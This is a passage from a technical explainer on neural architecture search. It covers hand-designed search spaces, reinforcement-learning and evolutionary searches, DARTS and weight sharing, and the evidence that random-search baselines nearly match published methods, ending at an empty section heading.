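# Automated neural architecture search, from hand-written search spaces to research agents directed in plain language

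## What an architecture search consists of

Neural architecture search (NAS) uses an algorithm to choose the layout of a neural network. The algorithm starts from a defined set of possible layouts, tests some of them and returns the best it finds. Researchers have tried versions of this since the late 1980s, according to *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey by White, Safari and colleagues (2023). It drew wide attention only after Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network to propose layouts for others and produced image classifiers nearly as good as the best designed by people. Researchers later widened the search from layouts to the mathematical functions inside a network and the rules for training it. The newest systems use language models that write the code for a candidate, run it and read the result.

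### A small network and how it trains

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values. The example in 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?* reads handwritten digits. Its input is a 28-by-28-pixel image, given as 784 brightness values between 0 and 1. Its output is ten numbers, one for each digit, and the network's answer is the digit with the largest number. Two "hidden" layers of 16 units each sit between the input and the output. A unit holds a single number, and a layer is a group of units that all take their inputs from the layer before.

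Every connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how much one unit's value counts toward the other's. To get a unit's value, the program multiplies each incoming value by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, adds another adjustable number (the bias) and passes the total through an activation function. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* works through one unit without a bias, where inputs of 2, −1 and 3 with weights of −1.3, 0.6 and 0.4 give a total of −2.0. The sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, turns −2.0 into about 0.12. The ReLU, which is now more common, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it would give 0 here. Without an activation function, extra layers would add nothing, because the whole stack would amount to one big weighted sum.

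The digit network has 784 × 16 weights going into the first hidden layer, 16 × 16 into the second and 16 × 10 into the output. With 42 biases, that comes to 13,002 adjustable numbers. Nobody sets them by hand. A training program shows the network labeled images, computes a loss (a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers) and then shifts every weight and bias slightly to bring the loss down. The rule for making those shifts is the optimizer. The simplest optimizer, gradient descent, works out how the loss L would change with each weight w and moves the weight a little way in the other direction:

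$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here η is the learning rate, which controls the step size. More elaborate optimizers alter the step, for example by taking earlier slopes into account.

A network can reach a low loss on its training images by fitting their quirks, so the designer holds some labeled images back from training. Training loss is measured on the images the optimizer uses to adjust the weights, and validation loss is measured on the held-back images. If training loss keeps falling while validation loss climbs, the network is getting better at the training images and worse at reading digits in general.

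Training finds the 13,002 weights and biases, but it does not determine whether the network has two hidden layers or three, 16 units in each or 32, or sigmoids or ReLUs. The teaching example's author chose 16 because it "was simply a nice number to fit on the screen." With 32 units in each hidden layer, the network would have 26,506 weights and biases, and it might read digits better or worse. A network's architecture is its layout of operations and connections. Hyperparameters are settings that someone fixes before training, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. The two overlap, because the number of layers is also part of the architecture.

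### The seven steps

A team that wants to replace that arbitrary choice with a tested one follows seven steps: choose the goal and metric; define what may change; propose candidates; implement them; test them with little compute; select the promising ones for further testing; and confirm the winner at full scale and adopt it.

The choice of metric matters because a search will exploit whatever the metric rewards. Google's glossary gives the example of a city where snow falls on 25 days in a century. A program that predicts "no snow" every day is 99.93% accurate there but useless, and an architecture search that maximized accuracy could return such a program as its winner. The metric also has to allow fair comparison between candidates. Language-model searches often use bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), because it allows comparison between models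 that divide text into different vocabularies. When choosing the metric, the team also limits how much computing the search may use and perhaps how large the final network may be.

The next component is the search space, the set of all candidates that the search can propose. For the digit reader, the team might allow one, two or three hidden layers, with 8, 16, 32 or 64 units in each, and either the sigmoid or the ReLU throughout. That gives 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 combinations of sizes and, with two activation functions, 168 candidates. White and colleagues point out that searching a space like this, where the pattern of connections never varies, could equally be called hyperparameter tuning. Architecture search proper usually lets the connections vary as well, for instance by allowing a layer to take input from any earlier layer. The number of candidates then rises fast, and common spaces range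 from a few thousand to more than 10²⁰. A small space with many decisions already made by hand is easier to search, but it leaves less chance of finding anything new.

A team could try all 168 digit readers, but with 10²⁰ candidates it needs a search strategy, a rule for picking which candidate to try next. The strategy may be random choice, or evolution, which makes small changes to the best candidates so far. It may be reinforcement learning, which trains a program to propose candidates by rewarding it for good ones. A language model can also propose the next candidate based on the earlier results.

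Implementing a candidate means turning the proposal into code that runs. This takes almost no work for the digit readers, since one short program with a few settings covers all 168. It takes more when a candidate can be any idea, because a person or a program has to write new code, which can fail. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, had two language models run experiments for 27 days on detecting collisions in dashcam video. When runs crashed, the system asked a language model to diagnose the error and patch the code. It made 64 such repairs, and 52 worked at the first attempt. Li also found four bugs in the surrounding software. The best score jumped as each was fixed, and those four fixes produced most of the improvement over the whole campaign. Someone looking only at the score curve would have attributed that improvement to the search.

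Fully training every candidate takes too long, so researchers use a proxy evaluation, which is a short run or a small model that stands in for the full one. If one digit reader took an hour to train, training all 168 would take a week on one machine. A test a tenth as long would cut that to about 17 hours. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, give each candidate 30% of its planned training, with a cap of one hour on a graphics processor. The short test may rank candidates differently from full training, because a network that improves quickly at the start can finish behind one that improves slowly.

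That danger is one reason to promote several candidates, not just the leader. Promotion means retesting a promising candidate with more compute, more data or a larger model. Jeong and colleagues fully train the eight candidates with the best validation results and keep the best of those. Another reason to promote several is that two equally good networks will score slightly differently because training starts from random weights, so the top score among 168 is likely to be partly due to luck.

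Because a search picks its winner by validation score, that score overstates how good the winner is. Careful researchers therefore keep a third set of examples, the test set, and look at it only after they have chosen. Jeong and colleagues never show test results to their system. A change adopted for real use must also work outside the conditions of the search. For example, to enter the leaderboard of nanochat, an open-source project for training small language models, a change must let a model match the score of OpenAI's older model GPT-2 in less training time than the current record. The change must also work across models of different depths.

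The experiment loop is a cycle of proposing, implementing, testing, and keeping or discarding candidates, and it may repeat thousands of times. The goal and the search space usually stay fixed while it runs, and confirmation comes afterward.

### The standard three-part description

Most of the NAS literature uses a shorter description, which Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018) set out in an earlier survey. They sort methods by search space, search strategy and performance estimation strategy. The search strategy picks an architecture from the search space, the performance estimation strategy returns an estimate of how good it is, and the search strategy uses that estimate to pick again. White and colleagues write the underlying problem as one minimization inside another:

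$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; L_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \operatorname{argmin}_{w} \, L_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

Here 𝒜 is the search space, a is one architecture in it, and w stands for the weights. The right-hand part is ordinary training, which finds the weights w\*(a) with the lowest training loss for a given architecture. The left-hand part is the search, which finds the architecture whose trained version has the lowest validation loss. Following the formula exactly requires a complete training run for every architecture the search considers, which is why so much of the field's effort has gone into estimates that need less compute.

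The three parts correspond to defining what may change, proposing candidates and testing them with little compute. They largely leave out the other four steps. This was a reasonable simplification when people wrote the code for every possible candidate in advance and the search ended with a single network to train properly. It omits a lot when a machine writes code and follows up its own results, so anyone judging a claim that a search was "automated" needs to ask about all seven steps.

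The three parts cannot always be separated. Many methods use weight sharing, in which they train one large network containing all the candidates and then score each candidate without training it alone. White and colleagues note that these methods pick and score candidates together, so the division into strategy and estimation no longer applies. The division fits language-model agents better. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats such a system as a policy that searches and an evaluator that scores, working under a budget. A higher score may mean that the policy found a better candidate or that the evaluator is rewarding something other than real quality, and a leaderboard does not show which.

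### Three generations

In the first generation of modern NAS, people wrote out the search space by hand (layer types, sizes and ways to connect them) and an algorithm chose among the combinations. In the second, people supplied a small set of basic mathematical operations, such as addition, multiplication and the square root, and an algorithm combined them into new activation functions, new optimizers or occasionally whole models. In the third, a language model proposes changes and writes them as code. It becomes a research agent when it has tools to run experiments and read the results over many steps. *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) is an agent setup of this kind, built around written instructions from a person. The generations overlap in time, and some recent systems combine them.

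The table gives the usual division of labor. "Program" means conventional software that people wrote, including the search algorithm.

| Step | Hand-written search spaces | Searches over small operation sets | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the goal and metric | People | People | People |
| Define what may change | People list layer types, sizes and connections | People list operations and rules for combining them | People set the limits; in some systems the model builds the space |
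| Propose candidates | Program | Program | Language model, sometimes together with a program |
| Implement them | Program assembles code that people wrote | Program assembles code that people wrote | Language model writes and repairs the code |
| Test them cheaply | Program, on a schedule that people chose | Program, on small tasks that people chose | Agent or program starts the runs; people usually fix the scoring |
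| Select and promote | Program ranks; people retune and retrain the winner | Program ranks; people choose finalists to retest | Agent or fixed rule keeps and discards; people often decide what goes to larger scale |
| Confirm at full scale and adopt | People | People | People decide; agents may run the tests |

The systems in the last column differ a great deal, most clearly in the second row. Li's agents chose freely within a search space that people had fixed: six pretrained video or image models, five ways to process a sequence of frames, four ways to pool the result, and a list of training settings, for 108,000 discrete combinations in all. In Jeong and colleagues' system, the language model creates most of the search space. It designs a network, marks the parts that could be swapped, and writes up to eight alternatives for each part. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm then searches the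 combinations.

How much people do, shown in the last column, is also partly a matter of choice, so two teams could run the same software and fill in the table differently. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), a system that takes a research project from reading to finished paper, offers seven settings for human involvement, from none to approval at every stage. One intermediate setting stops only for the literature screening, the experiment design and the final quality review. Its designers argue that human judgment is most useful at a few such points, and that checking every step loses the time that automation saves.

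## Defining a search space by hand and searching it

Evolutionary searches for neural networks go back to 1989, and by 2002 the NEAT method could evolve a network's connections along with its weights (Real, Moore and colleagues, *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, 2017). *Designing Neural Network Architectures using Reinforcement Learning* (Baker, Gupta and colleagues, 2016) reported that these methods had not yet matched hand-designed networks on standard benchmarks.

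Most of the searches below were for convolutional networks, which were then the standard image classifiers. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. One layer applies many filters, and each filter produces its own grid of values for the next layer. The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step, so a stride of two halves the height and width of the grid. Pooling replaces each small patch with its maximum or average. A skip connection carries a layer's output past the next layer to a later one.

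### A controller that writes network descriptions

Zoph and Le looked for a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 color photographs, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes. They trained candidates on 45,000 images, validated them on 5,000 and kept the other 10,000 for the final test.

Before the search could run, the researchers had to list the options for each layer: a filter height of 1, 3, 5 or 7, a width of 1, 3, 5 or 7, and 24, 36, 48 or 64 filters. These options allow 64 kinds of layer, so a 15-layer network has about 10²⁷ possible descriptions, even before counting skip connections. Some experiments also included strides of 1, 2 and 3. Every layer used ReLU and batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values during training.

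A second neural network, the controller, picks from the menu. It is a recurrent network, which produces a sequence one item at a time and takes each item as input for the next. For the first layer, the controller assigns a probability to each of the four filter heights, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. Given that height, the controller assigns probabilities to the four widths, and so on through this layer and the ones after it. At each layer, it also computes the probability of a skip connection from each earlier layer. Some of these draws do not fit together, so the program follows repair rules that people wrote. For example, it feeds the image to any layer with no input, and it adds a border of zeros to smaller grids when they join larger ones.

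The program then builds this "child" network and trains it for 50 epochs (passes through the training images). The reward is the cube of the child's best validation accuracy in the last five epochs. Cubing widens the gaps between good networks, so accuracies of 90% and 95% become rewards of about 0.73 and 0.86.

Ordinary gradient descent cannot carry this reward back to the controller, because random draws stand between the controller's weights and the child's accuracy, and there is no slope to follow through a draw. Zoph and Le therefore used a policy gradient, a reinforcement-learning method that estimates the slope from a batch of samples:

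$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} (R_k - b) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a_{k,t} \mid \text{earlier choices})$$

Here θ stands for the controller's weights, and J(θ) is the average reward a controller with those weights would earn. The symbol ∇ means the gradient, or the rate of change with respect to each weight. The batch contains m child networks, numbered by k. Each description consists of T choices, and a_k,t is the choice at step t for child k. The term p_θ is the probability the controller gave that choice, given the earlier choices in the same description. R_k is the reward of child k, and b is a running average of earlier results. Training then moves the controller's weights a small step along this gradient to increase the average reward.

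Suppose b is 0.78. A child with 94% validation accuracy gets a reward of about 0.83, so R_k − b is positive, and the update makes every choice in its description more likely. A child with 90% accuracy gets about 0.73, so its choices become less likely. The formula weights every choice in a network by the same R_k − b, even if only one of them mattered, so it takes many networks to separate good choices from bad ones.

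The search ran 100 copies of the controller with eight child networks each, using 800 graphics processors (GPUs) at once, and trained 12,800 networks in all. The original paper gives no duration. White and colleagues give two weeks. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) gives 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days, although it misprints the unit as GPU-hours. The longer figure is probably more accurate, because both researchers behind the original search also worked on the later paper.

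People did much of the work behind the best-known result, a test error of 3.65%. The controller's 15-layer network without strides or pooling had an error of 5.50%, and a version that also let it choose strides had an error of 6.01%. For the next version, Zoph and Le inserted two pooling layers, had the controller design 13 blocks of three layers each, and changed the filter counts it could choose from, which brought the error to 4.47%. They then added 40 filters to every layer of that design, which raised the number of adjustable values from 7.1 million to 37.4 million and lowered the error to 3.65%. After the search, they also tuned the learning rate and three other training settings with a small grid search, which tries combinations from a fixed list. The best hand-designed network in their comparison, a version of DenseNet, had an error of 3.46%.

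Baker and colleagues published a similar search, MetaQNN, in the same month and ran it on only ten GPUs. Their search space allowed square filters of size 1, 3 or 5 and at most two fully connected layers (the kind in the digit reader), and it ruled out two pooling layers in a row. They say they added most of these limits on the search space to make learning faster on limited hardware. The 2017 paper by Real and colleagues lists MetaQNN's CIFAR-10 error as 6.9%.

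### Searching for a cell and repeating it

Running the same search directly on ImageNet, with its 1.2 million larger images in 1,000 classes, would have taken far too much computation. Zoph and colleagues had noticed that the best hand-designed networks repeat a small pattern of layers, so they searched for the pattern alone on CIFAR-10 and then stacked copies of it into a larger network for ImageNet. Each copy has the same layout but learns its own weights. They called this pattern a cell and the resulting networks NASNets.

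A NASNet needs two kinds of cell. A normal cell leaves the height and width of its input unchanged, and a reduction cell halves them. Both take the outputs of the two previous cells as inputs. The controller builds a cell from five blocks, and each block takes five choices:

1. Pick a first input from the two cell inputs and the outputs of earlier blocks.
2. Pick a second input from the same options.
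3. Pick an operation for the first input.
4. Pick an operation for the second input.
5. Add the two results together or stack them side by side.

The cell's output combines all block outputs that no later block uses. Describing two cells of five blocks each takes 50 choices, regardless of the final network's depth. The 13 available operations included convolutions and pooling of several sizes, as well as the identity, which passes its input through unchanged. Zoph and colleagues chose these operations because they were common in the literature on convolutional neural networks.

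The search trained 20,000 small networks for 20 epochs each, using 500 GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days. The team then trained the top 250 to convergence and chose the best one. For ImageNet, they kept the cells from that network, chose the number of repeats and filters by hand, and trained the weights from scratch. The largest network reached 82.7% accuracy, 1.2 percentage points above the best published hand-designed network. An unpublished hand-designed network, SENet, had the same accuracy but needed almost twice as much computation per image.

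### Evolution in the same space

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, replaced the controller with a much simpler strategy. They kept the NASNet design of stacked cells, with a slightly different operation list. The search begins with 100 random architectures, which the program trains and scores. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw 25 architectures at random from the population.
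2. Copy the one with the highest validation accuracy.
3. Mutate the copy, usually by changing where one operation gets its input or by swapping one operation for another from the list.
4. Train and score the new architecture, add it to the population and drop the oldest member.

Older evolutionary methods usually drop the worst member of the sample. When scores are noisy, an architecture with a lucky score can then stay in the population for the whole search and produce many descendants. If the search always drops the oldest member instead, a design survives only by being copied, and each copy has to train well again. This explanation is a conjecture by Real and colleagues, who supported it with an artificial problem whose only difficulty was noisy scoring. Dropping the oldest also worked better there.

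Each search trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs in about seven days, or 3,150 GPU-days. The team enlarged the best 20 networks by hand-set amounts and retrained them for 600 epochs. The best network, AmoebaNet-A, matched NASNet's accuracy on ImageNet at a similar size (82.8% against 82.7%) and reached 83.9% when the team made it about five times larger. When the team ran evolution and reinforcement learning five times each with identical training code, both ended at similar accuracy, though evolution improved faster at the start.

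| Search | Networks trained | GPUs and time | GPU-days | CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaQNN | 2,700 | 10 for 8–10 days | 80–100 | 6.9% |
| First controller search | 12,800 | 800 for 14 or 28 days | 11,200 or 22,400 | 3.65% |
| NASNet | 20,000 | 500 for 4 days | 2,000 | 3.41% |
| AmoebaNet | 20,000 | 450 for about 7 days | 3,150 | 3.34% |

The NASNet and AmoebaNet errors are for networks of about the same size, with 3.3 and 3.2 million parameters. The methods can't be ranked by these errors, which differ by about as much as AmoebaNet's results vary between training runs. They can't be ranked by GPU-days either, because NASNet's search ran on a faster model of GPU than AmoebaNet's.

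### Counting the cells

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018) calculate the size of a similar space in their paper on *DARTS*, a faster search method that uses weight sharing. Their cell has two inputs and four nodes. Each node takes two different earlier outputs, applies one of seven operations to each, and adds the results.

The first node has only the two cell inputs to choose from, so there is one possible pair. The second node can also use the first node's output, which gives three possible pairs. The third has six and the fourth has ten:

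$$1 \times 3 \times 6 \times 10 = 180$$

Each node also chooses two operations from seven, which gives 7 × 7 = 49 possibilities per node:

$$180 \times 49^4 = 180 \times 5{,}764{,}801 \approx 1.04 \times 10^9$$

There are about a billion possible cells. A few are duplicates that differ only in how their nodes are numbered. Since the normal and reduction cells vary independently, the full space has about a billion squared, or 10¹⁸, architectures. A search that trains 20,000 networks covers a tiny fraction of them.

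### What lies outside the billion

All of those cells fit into one skeleton. Liu and colleagues searched with a stack of eight cells and built the final network from 20, with reduction cells one third and two thirds of the way through. They also fixed the number of inputs per node at two to allow a fair comparison with earlier work, so the search could not test whether three would be better.

The researchers also chose the seven operations by hand: four kinds of convolution, two kinds of pooling and the identity. Adding an eighth would raise the number of possible cells from 1.04 billion to about 3.02 billion. Roughly two thirds of the cells in the larger space would use the new operation, so the original search could not have found them.

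The training recipe is also outside the count, and it can matter more than the choice of cell. Zoph and colleagues trained the same small NASNet with and without cutout, a technique that blanks out part of each training image. Cutout lowered the error from 3.41% to 2.65%, a gain more than ten times as large as the gap between NASNet and AmoebaNet. They also invented a technique that drops connections at random, more often as training goes on, and reported that it significantly improved the final networks. A fair comparison between a searched architecture and a hand-designed one therefore requires the same recipe for both.

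People also choose the task. NASNet's cells worked well on ImageNet after a search on CIFAR-10, but cells do not always transfer well to a new dataset. Liu and colleagues searched on Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, and found a cell for predicting text that beat a well-tuned hand-designed network there. On the larger WikiText-2, the same cell did worse than that network.

A longer search cannot add an operation that is missing from the list. The controller has outputs only for the listed options, and a mutation only replaces one operation with another from the same list. Combining listed operations can sometimes substitute for a missing one. For example, two 3-by-3 convolutions in a row cover the same area as one 5-by-5 convolution. But no combination of operations on the NASNet list produces attention, the central operation of the transformer, which underlies most modern language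 models. Attention computes from the input how much each position should draw on every other position, and this requires multiplying two sets of computed values together. NASNet's blocks can only add or stack their results, not multiply them.

A search space can exclude accurate networks even when it places few limits on their size. The 2017 evolution experiment by Real and colleagues set no maximum depth and put few restrictions on the numerical settings of each layer. It started from single-layer networks with no convolutions and evolved classifiers with 5.4% error on CIFAR-10. But its search space contained only three of the nine hand-designed networks in the paper's comparison, and it excluded DenseNet, the most accurate of the nine.

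### Writing a grammar instead of a list

One response is to describe the space with a grammar, a set of rules that expand a symbol into smaller parts until only operations remain. *Construction of Hierarchical Neural Architecture Search Spaces based on Context-free Grammars* (2022) showed that grammars could represent the common cell spaces, including that of DARTS. Ericsson, Espinosa and colleagues (2024), in *einspace*, wrote a broader grammar that covers convolutional networks and transformers in a single space. It has four main rules for expanding a module, M:

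| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M → M M | Put two modules in sequence |
| M → B M A | Split the data into branches, process them, merge them |
| M → P M R | Rearrange the data, process it, rearrange it again |
| M → C | Insert one computation and stop expanding |

Each remaining symbol stands for an operation from a short list. A merge (A), for example, can be addition, stacking or matrix multiplication, and a computation (C) can be a linear layer, a normalization, a ReLU, a softmax (which turns numbers into proportions), a position encoding or the identity. A convolution uses the third rule to cut the image into patches, apply the same linear layer to each, and put the results back into a grid. Attention comes from splitting the data, applying linear layers, multiplying the branches and applying a softmax. The search mutates an architecture by picking one point in this expansion and regrowing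 everything below it at random.

The wider space did not produce better networks on average. Ericsson and colleagues tested it on eight unfamiliar classification tasks, where evolution from random networks averaged 74.7% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for ResNet18, a standard hand-designed network. PC-DARTS, which searches the much narrower DARTS space, averaged 80.3%. Most of its lead came from CIFARTile, a task built from CIFAR-10 photographs, where it scored 92.3% and evolution in the wider space scored 58.3%. The convolutions in the DARTS space already reflect a lot of human knowledge about photographs. Searches in the wider space did best when they started from good hand-designed networks. Starting from ResNet18 raised the average to 78.2%, and on a language task, starting from a mix of four kinds of hand-designed network gave 97.9%, compared with 90.1% for PC-DARTS.

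Jeong and colleagues point out that grammars shift the manual work from designing architectures to designing grammars. For einspace, Ericsson and colleagues had to choose the rules, limit the ways data could branch, and set the chance of stopping at 0.32 so that networks would not grow forever. The final part of the network, which turns features into a prediction, stays fixed. The grammar also has no way to repeat a computation along a sequence, so it leaves out recurrent networks and newer designs such as Mamba. The proposed remedy, a module that repeats whatever is inside it, would also be written by hand. AutoML-Zero avoids ready-made layers by building from basic mathematical operations, but it needed several thousand processors for days to rediscover linear layers and the ReLU.

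## Testing candidates cheaply and checking the search against random choice

The early searches trained each candidate from random weights, recorded its accuracy and threw the weights away. In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) reused the weights. Their method, ENAS, found cells for a CIFAR-10 classifier in 11.5 hours on one GPU, whereas NASNet had needed 2,000 GPU-days. But by the end of 2019, other researchers had shown that scores obtained without full training often ranked candidates in the wrong order, and that random choice did almost as well as some of the best-known search methods.

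### One set of weights for all candidates

ENAS builds one large network that contains every operation and connection in the search space. A candidate is a part of this network with the rest switched off. If two candidates apply the same convolution at the same place, they use the same filter weights. The search alternates between two phases:

1. The program holds the controller fixed and trains the shared weights for one pass through the training images. For each batch of images the controller draws a candidate, and only that candidate's weights change.
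2. The program holds the shared weights fixed and trains the controller, typically for 2,000 steps, with a policy gradient like Zoph and Le's. The reward is the candidate's accuracy on one small batch of validation images.

At the end of the search, the controller draws several candidates, and the program scores each on a single validation batch and trains only the top scorer from scratch. The best ENAS network had a test error of 2.89% with cutout, against 2.65% for NASNet. Pham and colleagues attribute the gap to training only one finalist, whereas the NASNet team fully trained many before choosing.

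When candidates share weights, each candidate's score depends on weights that thousands of others have also adjusted. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) notes that training with shared weights is not guaranteed to converge and keeps any single architecture from reaching its best performance. A candidate may score well because the shared weights happen to suit it.

### DARTS: choosing operations by gradient descent

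DARTS, by Liu and colleagues, keeps the shared weights but removes the controller. It runs all the operations at once and uses gradient descent to adjust how much each contributes, because gradient descent can't adjust an all-or-nothing choice between them.

During the search, every node in a cell takes input from every earlier node. Each of these connections carries eight operations, namely the seven counted in the previous section and a "zero" operation that stands for no connection. The output of the connection from node i to node j is a mixture:

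$$\text{mix}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{8} s_k \, f_k(x), \qquad s_k = \frac{e^{\alpha_k}}{e^{\alpha_1} + e^{\alpha_2} + \dots + e^{\alpha_8}}$$

Here x is the output of node i, f₁ to f₈ are the eight operations, and s_k is the share of operation k. Each connection has its own eight adjustable numbers α, and a softmax turns them into shares that add up to one. All the α values start at zero, which gives each operation a share of 1/8. If one α rises to 1 and the others stay at 0, that operation's share rises to about 0.28 and the others fall to about 0.10 each. A cell with four nodes has 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 connections, so it has 112 α values. All normal cells use the same 112, and the reduction cells use another set.

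The objective is the nested minimization from the first section, with α in place of the architecture a, so α minimizes the validation loss and the weights minimize the training loss. DARTS replaces the full training run inside that formula with a single step:

$$\nabla_\alpha L_{\text{val}}(w^*(\alpha), \alpha) \approx \nabla_\alpha L_{\text{val}}\big(w - \xi \nabla_w L_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha), \; \alpha\big)$$

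The symbol ξ is the size of the step. The program then alternates between two updates:

1. Change α to lower the validation loss, as estimated after one trial step of the weights.
2. Change the weights to lower the training loss, with α held fixed.

Setting ξ to zero skips the trial step. This reduced the CIFAR-10 search from 4 GPU-days to 1.5 but raised the final test error from 2.76% to 3.00%.

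Liu and colleagues trained the weights on half of the training images and adjusted α on the other half. The split matters because α can overfit just as weights can. When they adjusted both on all the images, two versions of the search produced cells with 3.56% and 4.16% error, both worse than the 3.29% they got from random search.

The last step turns the mixture into an ordinary network. For each node, the program ignores "zero" and keeps the two operations with the largest shares, each from a different earlier node. It discards the other operations and the weights from the search. The team ran the whole search four times, trained each resulting cell from scratch for 100 epochs, and picked the one with the best validation result. They then trained the full-size network built from that cell for 600 epochs.

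This cut can badly damage the network. In the example above, the leading operation supplied only 28% of the mixture, so the remaining network is very different from the one the search optimized. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest sharpening the softmax during the search until one operation dominates. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Proximal Iterations* (2019) points out that DARTS also has to compute every operation at every step. In addition, DARTS cannot control the final network's size because its loss ignores model size.

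### Scores that need no training

Training-free scores rate a network while its weights are still random. One kind measures how much the sets of active units overlap for different images, on the theory that a network that reacts to all images alike will have trouble telling them apart. Others use the gradients at the start of training.

*Resource-Efficient Iterative LLM-Based NAS with Feedback Memory* (Gu, Ignatov and Timofte, 2026) puts the best reported rank correlations between training-free scores and fully trained accuracy at about 0.5 to 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical order. Even 0.82 leaves about a third of the variation in rank unexplained, so these scores are safer for discarding bad candidates than for picking the best of the good ones. Gu, Ignatov and Timofte instead trained each candidate for one epoch.

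### How cheap tests mislead

The direct way to check a low-compute test is to train a sample of candidates in full and compare the two rankings. Even ordinary short training can fail this check, and scores from shared weights are noisier still. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, reran DARTS four times, trained the four resulting cells from scratch, and found that the best cell after 100 epochs was the worst after 600.

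Moving from a small search network to a larger final one may also introduce error. In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) trained 32 random architectures from the DARTS space at two depths, without weight sharing. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.54, so about 77% of pairs kept their order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some architectures moved 18 places. But depth may not have caused these changes, because changing only the random seed gave an even lower correlation of 0.48. The architectures were so close in accuracy that a single full training run could not rank them reliably. Agents that keep or discard changes after single runs face the same noise.

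DARTS can also fail in its own way, by filling the cell with skip connections. A skip connection has no weights to learn, so it is useful from the first step, while the convolutions beside it are still untrained. Its share of the mixture can grow early, which leaves the convolutions with less influence and a weaker training signal. After the cut, few of the remaining operations have weights to learn. The usual warning sign is a rising count of skip connections among the leading operations, sometimes while the validation loss of the mixture still looks healthy. *Λ-DARTS* (2022) is one attempt to prevent this "performance collapse". *LLM-NAS* (2025) lists a cell found by DARTS with only 68.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in a small benchmark space where good cells exceed 90%.

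The training recipe can also make a search method look better than it is, as the effect of cutout on NASNet suggested. Yang and colleagues trained eight random architectures from the DARTS space with ten different recipes, from a plain one to one with cutout, other augmentation methods, longer training and more filters per layer. Accuracy rose by more than 3 percentage points from the plainest recipe to the most elaborate, though not all of that gain comes from training, because the extra filters make the network larger. By comparison, the largest gain of any search method in their study over random architectures on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. A team that introduces a new recipe along with a new algorithm can separate their effects by training random architectures with the same recipe.

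### Random search with the same budget

Early papers used weak random baselines. Pham and colleagues compared their cells with a single random pair, and Liu and colleagues used the best of 24 random networks. Li and Talwalkar ran random search in the DARTS search space, with the same low-compute tests that the specialized methods used.

The first baseline combined random choice with early stopping. Each randomly chosen architecture trained for one epoch, the best quarter continued for four times as long, and the process repeated up to 300 epochs. On CIFAR-10, this tested more than 700 architectures in 9 GPU-days.

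The second baseline used shared weights. The program drew a random architecture for each batch of images and updated only that architecture's weights. It then scored 5,000 more random architectures with the finished weights and kept the best. Li and Talwalkar repeated this four times, trained the four winners from scratch for 600 epochs, and ran a final evaluation of the best one over ten seeds. Testing an architecture took about 4 GPU-hours with full training, 19 minutes with early stopping and less than a minute with shared weights.

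| Search on CIFAR-10 | GPU-days | Average test error | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 24 random networks (Liu and colleagues) | 4 | 3.29 ± 0.15% | 3.2 million |
| Random search with early stopping | 9 | 3.03 ± 0.13% | 2.2 million |
| Random search with shared weights | 9.7 | 2.85 ± 0.08% | 4.3 million |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 10 | 2.78 ± 0.12% | 3.3 million |

A better random baseline removed most of DARTS's lead. DARTS probably kept a small advantage on images, because six independent runs of random search with shared weights averaged 2.92% error, and the random-search network in the table was also larger. On Penn Treebank, random search with shared weights did better, with a perplexity of 55.5 against 55.9 for the DARTS rerun. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. But a second run of the same random search reached only 56.5, so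 the difference between its two runs was larger than the difference between the two methods.

Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers on new search methods from three leading conferences. They found none that an outsider could reproduce exactly, because each lacked some of the code, the random seeds or a record of how its team had tuned the final network.

Yang and colleagues widened the comparison to eight methods and five image datasets. For each pair, they searched eight times, drew eight random architectures from the same space, and trained all 16 with the same recipe. They measured the relative improvement:

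$$RI = 100 \times \frac{\text{Acc}_m - \text{Acc}_r}{\text{Acc}_r}$$

The 40 comparisons were between the average accuracy of the searched architectures and that of random ones. The search did worse than random sampling in 13 of them. The results ranged from −3.44% to +2.87%, and DARTS gained 0.32% on CIFAR-10. This test is easy to pass because the baseline is the average random architecture rather than the best of several.

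They also trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space with the standard DARTS recipe. Accuracy averaged 97.03% with a standard deviation of 0.23, and the worst architecture reached 96.18%. The published DARTS result, 97.24%, is less than one standard deviation above that average. Replacing the list of operations with a deliberately crude one shifted accuracy by only 0.18 points. Most of the quality in this space came from how people had designed and stacked the cells, so a search algorithm could add little. The result is much weaker evidence about spaces where candidates differ widely.

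### Benchmarks that work by look-up

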